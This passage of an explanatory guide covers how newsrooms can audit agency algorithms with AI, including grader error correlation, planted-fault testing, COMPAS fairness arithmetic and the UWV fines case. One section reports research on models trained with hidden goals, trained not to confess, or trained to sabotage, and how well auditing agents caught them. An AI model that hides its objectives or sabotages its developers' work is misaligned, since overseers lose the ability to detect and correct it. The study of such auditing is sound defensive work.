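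Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel had the equivalent of about 2.2 independent votes. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagreed about, so a panel should do better on clear questions of fact. Still, that error rate is too high for a newsroom to publish an accusation based only on a unanimous panel.

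Disagreement between models is more useful, because it shows which text a person needs to read. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models read 1,260 public comments on a US Department of Agriculture rule about what shops must stock to accept food benefits. The models recorded whether each comment supported the rule and what its main argument was. This is one of the few tests on real government material, and federal agencies are starting to use language models for this job.

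All four models identified support or opposition well, with an average accuracy of 93% to 96% on 150 comments labelled by hand. They differed widely on which arguments the comments made. When the models described each argument in their own words, all four chose the same theme for only 1.4% of comments. Giving them a list of 17 categories drawn up by experts raised that to 29.9%, but their accuracy on themes still ranged from 41% to 70%. A newsroom that checked only the labels for support or opposition would have approved all four models, and its published count of arguments would have depended heavily on which model it used.

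Some of the differences were between reasonable labels. A shop worker's complaint that food would spoil, for example, could count as an argument about waste or about burdens on small shops. A human annotator labelled 40 comments and changed 21 of those labels after seeing the models' labels, nine of them to a description that no labeller had given in the first round. The study had only one annotator, so it couldn't measure how often two people would have agreed. An auditor should have two people label some of the same cases and avoid headline figures that depend on categories they can't agree on.

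### When the auditor and the chatbot use the same vendor's model

Suppose the city's benefits chatbot runs on a GPT model and the newsroom grades its answers with another GPT model. If both have learned an out-of-date savings limit, the chatbot will state it and the grader will mark it correct. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together:

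both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, chance alone would make both wrong on a fraction p₁p₂ of claims. Shared mistakes add to that overlap by an amount that depends on ρ, the correlation between the models' errors. One study tested 15 downloadable models on true and false claims. When the researchers read each model's verdict from its internal activity, the average error correlation was 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families.

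With those correlations, suppose the chatbot answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong:

| Grader | Wrong answers it would miss |
|---|---|
| 10% error rate, mistakes unrelated to the chatbot's | 10 |
| 10% error rate, different family | 33 |
| 10% error rate, same family | 42 |
| 5% error rate, same family | 29 |

A grader from another vendor would catch nine more wrong answers, but a grader from the original family with half the error rate would catch 13 more. In the study itself, pairs of models accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time within families and 8.9% between families. With a second way of reading the models, the rate was higher between families. The study may understate the problem for audits, because its models judged fixed claims, and errors may overlap more when one model judges text that another has written. If the chatbot and the grader are the same model,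 they could share nearly all their errors.

Reporters should therefore find out which model the agency uses and avoid grading with it. Giving the grader an answer sheet helps more than switching to another vendor's model, because the grader can then compare two texts instead of relying on what it has learned about benefits.

Auditors can also look for contradictions by putting a claim and its opposite to both models. If both models accept that "a household with £20,000 in savings can get this benefit" and that it can't, they share an error, which auditors can detect without knowing the right answer. Applied to text answers adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors that Gorbett and colleagues found, depending on the dataset. It can't expose models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

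### A gap that does not exist

A tool can create a false difference between groups even if it finds real errors equally well in both. Suppose the newsroom uses one to look for mistakes in letters about benefit decisions, and 10% of the letters in each of two groups are wrong. The tool finds 74% of the wrong letters in both groups, about the same recall as the agent in the data broker study. But it clears 94% of the correct letters in group A and only 90% in group B, perhaps because group B's letters cite more complicated rules.

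| Per 1,000 letters | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong letters | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong letters that the tool flags | 74 | 74 |
| Correct letters that the tool flags | 54 | 90 |
| Error rate the tool reports | 12.8% | 16.4% |

The newsroom would see a gap of 3.6 percentage points that doesn't exist. The reported rate follows this formula, in which the clearance rate is the share of correct letters that the tool clears:

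reported rate = recall × true rate + (1 − clearance rate) × (1 − true rate)

Adding more letters won't help, because an ordinary significance test would find the false gap significant four times out of five with about 1,500 letters in each group, and more often with larger groups.

The remedy is a random ground-truth sample from each group. It gives the recall and the clearance rate, and the newsroom can then turn the formula around:

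true rate = (reported rate + clearance rate − 1) / (recall + clearance rate − 1)

- Group A: (0.128 + 0.94 − 1) / (0.74 + 0.94 − 1) = 0.068 / 0.68 = 10%
- Group B: (0.164 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.74 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.064 / 0.64 = 10%

The recall and clearance rates are estimates too. A sample of 200 letters from each group would contain only about 20 wrong ones, and the corrected rates could easily be off by 5 to 7 points, which is more than the gap in question. With 1,000 letters from each group, the margin would be about 2.5 to 3 points. A newsroom with a small sample can show that its tool is unreliable for this comparison, but not that the two groups get equally accurate letters.

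### Checking the tool in order

The checks work best in this order, because the early ones can show that the later ones aren't worth doing:

1. **Label a random sample by hand for each group.** The labellers shouldn't see the tool's answers first. The sample must include cases that the tool cleared, since otherwise nobody can tell what it missed.
2. **Plant known faults.** Mix them with real material and count how many the tool finds.
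3. **Repeat the work with another model family.** A person should read the cases on which the models disagree.
4. **Have a person verify every case that the newsroom publishes.** They should use the original document, not the agent's summary of it.
5. **Report the tool's error rates.** The published method should give recall and clearance rates for each group, along with refusals, failed runs and the model's version.

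The third check is better at finding new faults than at confirming ones already found. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which used models to look for known defects in tests of AI agents, one model found 45.8% of the defects, or 66.7% when it was also given information about how agents had attempted the tasks. Five models together found 83.3% without that information and 87.5% with it. Combining the models' lists also combines their false alarms, so there is more to read.

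### What planted faults have shown

AI companies have used planted faults to test their own auditing methods. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025) described an exercise in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked other teams to find it. In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same task to an AI agent that could question the model, search its training data and examine its internals. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of standard runs, often failing because it stuck to an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

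Anthropic tested two other agents at the same time. One built tests for a behaviour that researchers had named, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with each model and brought out 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to read the transcripts to spot them. Anthropic warned that it had developed the first agent on the same puzzle it used as the test, and that planted faults may not resemble natural ones.

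Newer tools score higher on a larger set of puzzles. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and trained them not to confess. An agent that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0% overall and 86.6% on the easiest group of models. The scoring was generous, because the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so current models could do better. The rise from 13% to 58.0% doesn't measure progress, because the puzzles and scoring differ too much.

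Those tests didn't show how often an agent would accuse a harmless model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included two harmless models alongside three they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts correctly identified all five models within two hours. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two saboteurs, but the software left it out when summarising thousands of transcripts. A newsroom should likewise have a person read the most suspicious cases, regardless of the agent's summary.

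All of these were company models, and most of the faults were stranger than anything likely in a benefits office. But the method is easy to adapt. A newsroom that searches 10,000 contracts for undeclared AI systems could add 20 invented contracts for such systems to its own copy and see how many the agent finds. If it finds 15, its recall is probably between 51% and 91%. Reporters should base the invented contracts on real ones that were hard to spot, because obvious ones wouldn't test the agent. They also have to remove all 20 before writing the story.

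### Whether checking uses up the time saved

When the aim is to estimate an error rate, the tool saves a newsroom relatively little work, because people still have to label hundreds of letters and verify every published case. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and co-authors (2025) that when the grader is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction can reduce the hand labelling by more than half. In the two-group example, even the most efficient correction would save only about 37% of the hand labels for group A and 27% for group B.

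The tool saves much more work when the aim is to find individual errors. Suppose there are 10,000 letters, the tool performs as it did for group A, and a person needs five minutes to check each letter. Checking every letter would take about 830 hours. The tool would flag 1,280 letters, which a person could check in 107 hours, and labelling a random sample of 500 would add 42 hours. The newsroom would confirm 740 wrong letters and miss 260, with less than a fifth of the work.

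With only 600 letters, a person could read them all in 50 hours, and nobody would need to validate a tool.

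## Getting a finding accepted and acted on

A newsroom that has confirmed 740 wrong letters still has to get the benefits office to take responsibility for them. The office can call the sample unrepresentative, say the reporters misread the rules, or announce that it fixed the problem last spring. Those replies are harder to defend if other people can rerun the analysis, the office has already had a fair chance to object, an outside expert has reviewed the work, and some of the recipients will speak publicly. ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, had most of these advantages but still ended in a disagreement that more data could not settle.

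### Two correct descriptions of COMPAS

In May 2016, ProPublica published an analysis of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS scores each person's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, then checked court records for a new offence within two years.

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
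| Share who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Share scored 5 or more, among those who did not reoffend (false alarm rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share scored below 5, among those who did reoffend (missed-case rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share who reoffended, among those scored 5 or more (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its accusation of bias on the two error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a high score. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, answered in July 2016 with a report that relied on precision. The company argued that a score should mean the same thing whoever has it, because a judge sees the score without knowing whether the defendant will reoffend. COMPAS did well by that standard, since about six in ten high scorers in each group reoffended.

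Within months, researchers proved that no score could have satisfied both sides. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published one version of the proof in 2016. Alexandra Chouldechova's version needs only arithmetic:

false alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

Here p is the base rate, v the precision and m the missed-case rate. Correct flags make up p(1 − m) of the group, and each comes with (1 − v)/v false ones on average. Dividing the false flags' share of the group by the share of people who don't reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false alarm rate.

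Suppose a score has a precision of 60% and a missed-case rate of 35% in both groups, and each group has 2,000 people:

| | Base rate 51% | Base rate 39% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 1,020 | 780 |
| Correct flags (65% of them) | 663 | 507 |
| All flags, at 60% precision | 1,105 | 845 |
| False flags | 442 | 338 |
| People who do not reoffend | 980 | 1,220 |
| False alarm rate | 45% | 28% |

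The gap of 17 percentage points comes entirely from the base rates. A vendor could remove it and keep precision at 60%, but the score would then miss about 60% of reoffenders in the first group and 35% in the second. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the score never raises a false alarm.

The base rates are disputable because the records cover arrests and charges rather than crimes. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, some of the difference between 51% and 39%, and some of the apparent precision, reflects policing.

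Reporters should have an AI agent calculate both measures before publication, so that they know which figure the agency will cite in response. As with the Amsterdam figures, the agent can't decide which standard the court owes a defendant. Under discrimination law in many countries, the legality of a practice depends on whether it puts one group at a particular disadvantage and whether the agency can justify it, so a newsroom could start by asking a lawyer which measure fits that test.

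### A package that opponents can rerun

The argument over COMPAS progressed this far because ProPublica put its data and code online. Northpointe's researchers used the data for their reply, and academics have used it ever since. In 2019, one of those academics, Matias Barenstein, found a mistake. ProPublica had excluded people with less than two years of records if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. Correcting this cut the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It also lowered the precision, but hardly changed the false alarm and missed-case rates that ProPublica had relied on.

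An audit that used AI needs a larger package: the registered plan, the code, the hand-labelled sample, the prompts, the model version and every answer the model gave. The answers are essential because rerunning the model may produce different ones. If the data contains real claimants' files, the newsroom can publish artificial records instead and let a reviewer see the real files under a confidentiality agreement.

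A good test of the package is whether someone who did not work on the audit can use it to reproduce the published numbers. A fresh AI agent can do this cheaply, as long as it cannot see the results. The test checks whether the instructions are complete, but it wouldn't necessarily have caught ProPublica's mistake, because rerunning the same code reproduces the same error.

### The agency's reply and the outside reviewer

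Northpointe sent ProPublica a letter disputing the analysis before publication, and ProPublica quoted it in the article. The city in the welfare case deserves the same chance to respond. The reporters should finish saving their evidence before they write to the city. A specific question, such as "Which of these 20 letters do you consider correct, and under which rule?", is much harder to dismiss than a general request for comment. If the city points out a real mistake, the reporters can correct it before they publish.

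Most outside review of ProPublica's COMPAS analysis came after publication, when positions had hardened. A sceptical statistician who read the draft would probably have asked what share of high scorers in each group reoffended. ProPublica's published method included that figure, but the main article led with the error rates, which let Northpointe present the figure as a rebuttal. A benefits audit also needs a reviewer who knows the law, and neither reviewer's fee should depend on what they conclude. Reporters could first have an AI agent argue the agency's side, so that the reviewers don't have to spend time on obvious objections.

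### People who can be named

ProPublica opened its article with Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old who had briefly taken a child's bicycle, and Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old shoplifter with a conviction for armed robbery. COMPAS rated Borden, who is Black, high risk and Prater, who is white, low risk. Two years later, only Prater was back in prison. The comparison showed readers what a false alarm was, although two cases can't prove anything about the error rates.

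Courts usually require a claimant whom the system affected. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued South Wales Police after its facial recognition cameras had apparently scanned him while he was shopping and again at a protest. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him, finding that the force had breached its equality duty by not doing enough to check whether the software was biased, partly because the manufacturer kept the training data secret. The court did not find that the software was in fact biased. British outsiders may therefore be able to win by showing that an agency did not adequately check its system, which is often far easier to prove than discrimination.

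A claimant who is named criticising the office that pays her rent takes a risk that the newsroom doesn't, so she should be able to withdraw until the day of publication. Naming someone whose case is weak in other respects, for instance because she did miss a deadline, also lets the agency discuss that weakness instead of the finding.

### Evidence made with AI

Courts have rejected AI-assisted evidence because of problems that an auditor can avoid. In a New York dispute over a family trust in 2024, an expert witness had checked his calculations with Microsoft's Copilot but couldn't remember what he had asked it. The judge asked Copilot a similar question on three court computers and got three slightly different answers. He ruled that lawyers must disclose evidence generated by AI and that a court should hold a hearing on its reliability before admitting it. In January 2025, a federal judge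 in Minnesota threw out a Stanford professor's statement about deepfakes because GPT-4o had inserted references to articles that don't exist.

In August 2025, the committee that oversees the American federal courts' rules published a draft rule on machine-generated evidence. Evidence of this kind, if presented without an expert witness, would have to meet the standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient data and a reliable method, properly applied. The draft made no exception for government software, so it could have helped a defendant in a federal trial challenge a score produced by an agency's software.

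The safest course is to use AI to find errors and other means to prove them. If a person has compared each of the 740 letters with the law, a court can read the letters and need not trust the model that found them. But an estimate that 10% of all letters are wrong depends on the model's labels, so an expert would have to explain the tool's error rates under cross-examination. Parliamentary committees have looser rules and can accept either kind of evidence. The newsroom should still keep the two separate, because an agency will look for the weakest figure in the file.

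### Whether audits change anything

Most evidence on whether audit findings are accepted and acted on comes from published audits and court cases, neither of which is a fair sample. In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues collected 341 academic audits from 2018 to 2022 and reviewed examples of audits by journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultants. They conclude that only some audits lead to accountability, and that effects such as a redesign, a ban or a new policy are "fairly uncommon". They divide an audit into four stages: discovering a harm, choosing a standard, measuring performance, and communicating the result to people who can act on it, a stage that an audit published at a computing conference may never reach.

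*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same study, that audits outside universities often bring sanctions or changes. Its example is the UK Information Commissioner's fine against TikTok over children's data, but the Commissioner is a regulator with the power to impose fines. Birhane and colleagues chose their non-academic cases as examples, so nobody can use them to calculate a success rate for newsrooms. Their academic search also left out general journals such as *Science*, which may have published some of the most influential audits. Outcomes vary widely. Rotterdam had dropped its model before the reporters published, and New York's mayor moved to close MyCity 22 months after the first reports.

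*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) has better numbers on how legal disputes end. Stewart examined 168 cases about algorithms in 19 countries, covering government benefits and criminal justice as well as private hiring, housing and credit. He counted a case as a success if it ended in a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment or court order for the claimant, or a regulator's formal finding.

| Claimants' access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still open |
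|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among resolved cases, claimants with some access won 101 of 109, and those with none won 1 of 11. All six claimants who lost despite having full access were suing online platforms, which American law shields from liability for what their users post. Explanations made little difference. In four of the cases without access, the organisation had explained its decision in detail, and the claimants lost all four.

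These figures don't mean that getting the records raises the chance of winning from 9% to 93%, because lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and a strong case is more likely both to get access and to win. Stewart acknowledges this and makes no causal claim. He also drew cases from regulators' published enforcement actions, whose settlements and formal findings are successes by definition. One person coded every case, although he recoded 50 of them two weeks later and gave the same answer on access in 47. The paper's tables also disagree on whether 11 or 13 cases without access have been resolved.

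The coding of borderline evidence creates another problem. A claimant who could make a specific, testable claim about the system counted as having partial access, and one with only a general complaint counted as having none. The table therefore partly compares well-documented cases with vague ones. This is encouraging for a newsroom, because an outside audit can turn a general complaint into a specific one. For example, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission won $365,000 from iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software rejected older applicants. According to the commission's complaint, an applicant had reapplied with a later date of birth and been offered an interview.

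An agency can also lose in court because of its secrecy. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, even though the government had never disclosed the risk model. The judges held that the law made the system too hard to check. This ruling is hard to reconcile with Stewart's statement that only one case succeeded without access, a Californian case that was resolved by public pressure.

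Eric Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS in his sentencing, and in July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It reasoned partly that he could check the answers that went into his score and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. COMPAS stayed in use, but the court cited ProPublica's outside audit, published two months earlier, and required reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges that some studies had raised questions about the scores' treatment of minorities.

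### Making judges' trust depend on an audit

American judges often accept an agency's technical judgement because they can't easily evaluate it themselves. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes "deference to audit" for agencies' AI systems. Instead of trusting an agency's expertise, courts would verify that it had audited its system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. The agency would keep a dossier on each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If changes to a model in effect changed the rule it applies, the agency would have to go through the legal process for changing a rule.

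The proposal makes agencies responsible for auditing their own AI, and also gives the Government Accountability Office and inspectors general a role as auditors. Self-auditing is a weakness if judges defer to an agency's favourable report on itself. But the dossier would be an obvious document for outsiders to request, and a newsroom that found the benefits chatbot wrong on a fifth of questions could ask why the official audit had missed the errors. Those missed errors would give a court a concrete reason not to defer to the agency, which a general complaint that the software is opaque rarely does.

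### What insiders supplied at UWV

On 5 October 2026, the Dutch newspaper AD and the television programme EenVandaag reported that the fraud unit of UWV, the national employee benefits agency, fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more heavily. The figures came from an internal analysis that UWV's board had had since December 2025. According to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*, it covered 1,682 case files:

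| Region | Non-Dutch surnames among people in the files | Their share of fines |
|---|---|---|
| Alkmaar, Amsterdam and Utrecht | 44% | 74% |
| South, including Eindhoven and Heerlen | 36% | 71% |

Per head, people with non-Dutch surnames received about 3.6 times as many fines as other people in the first region and 4.4 times as many in the second. In the south they paid 98% of the total amount, though that figure is based on fewer files.

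The reports describe these fines as decisions by staff and do not attribute them to an algorithm. One MP blamed "the UWV's own people" rather than its systems. Software may still have selected some of the files for investigation. The clearest trace of selection by origin was in a written work instruction from 2015 for detecting sham employment contracts, which listed the applicant's country of origin as a possible risk factor. UWV says it never used that criterion and removed it in 2020. EenVandaag's *Racisme en discriminatie bij afdeling handhaving UWV* (2026) found that someone had only drawn a thin line through the words, leaving them legible.

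No outside test of UWV's software would have revealed that the agency had measured the gap itself, that its analysts had recommended further research, or that nobody had done that research. The lawyer Ayhan Kara supplied the uncensored work instruction. AD could then compare it with an official letter in which UWV had told a court that it used no risk characteristics.

The analysis is weaker evidence than it appears from the headline figures. EenVandaag says it is not known exactly which files the analysts compared, and the published figures don't show whether people who had broken the same rule got different fines. Dagblad010's *Vijlbrief* (2026) reports that UWV called the data and method not suitable enough for drawing conclusions and said it was waiting for a broader study. That objection is reasonable, but UWV had already had ten months to start the research its analysts wanted. Insiders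 also told EenVandaag that the broader study mainly compares UWV's offices with each other. UWV would not let the reporters see the study's terms.

Publication brought a response much faster than the internal report had. The minister called for a thorough investigation the same day. Three days later, the MPs Bamenga and Neijenhuis asked the government in writing whether selecting people by country of origin or pregnancy was discrimination, and how long both had been on the list (*De berichtgeving over discriminatie bij de afdeling Handhaving van UWV*, 2026). The minister, Vijlbrief, sent parliament his answers on 19 November (*Antwoord op vragen van de leden Bamenga en Neijenhuis over de berichtgeving*, 2026).

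The welfare city's newsroom could take a similar approach by requesting any internal comparison of fines or investigations between groups, without mentioning algorithms. An agent could search committee papers for signs that such a comparison exists and check the arithmetic if the newsroom receives it. Finding someone willing to explain what happened to the comparison afterwards takes longer. More than ten current and former staff spoke to the Dutch reporters, most of them anonymously. Minke van den Berg gave her name because she had retired. She had conducted exit interviews for the fraud unit and heard departing colleagues say that people with foreign names got extra screening.
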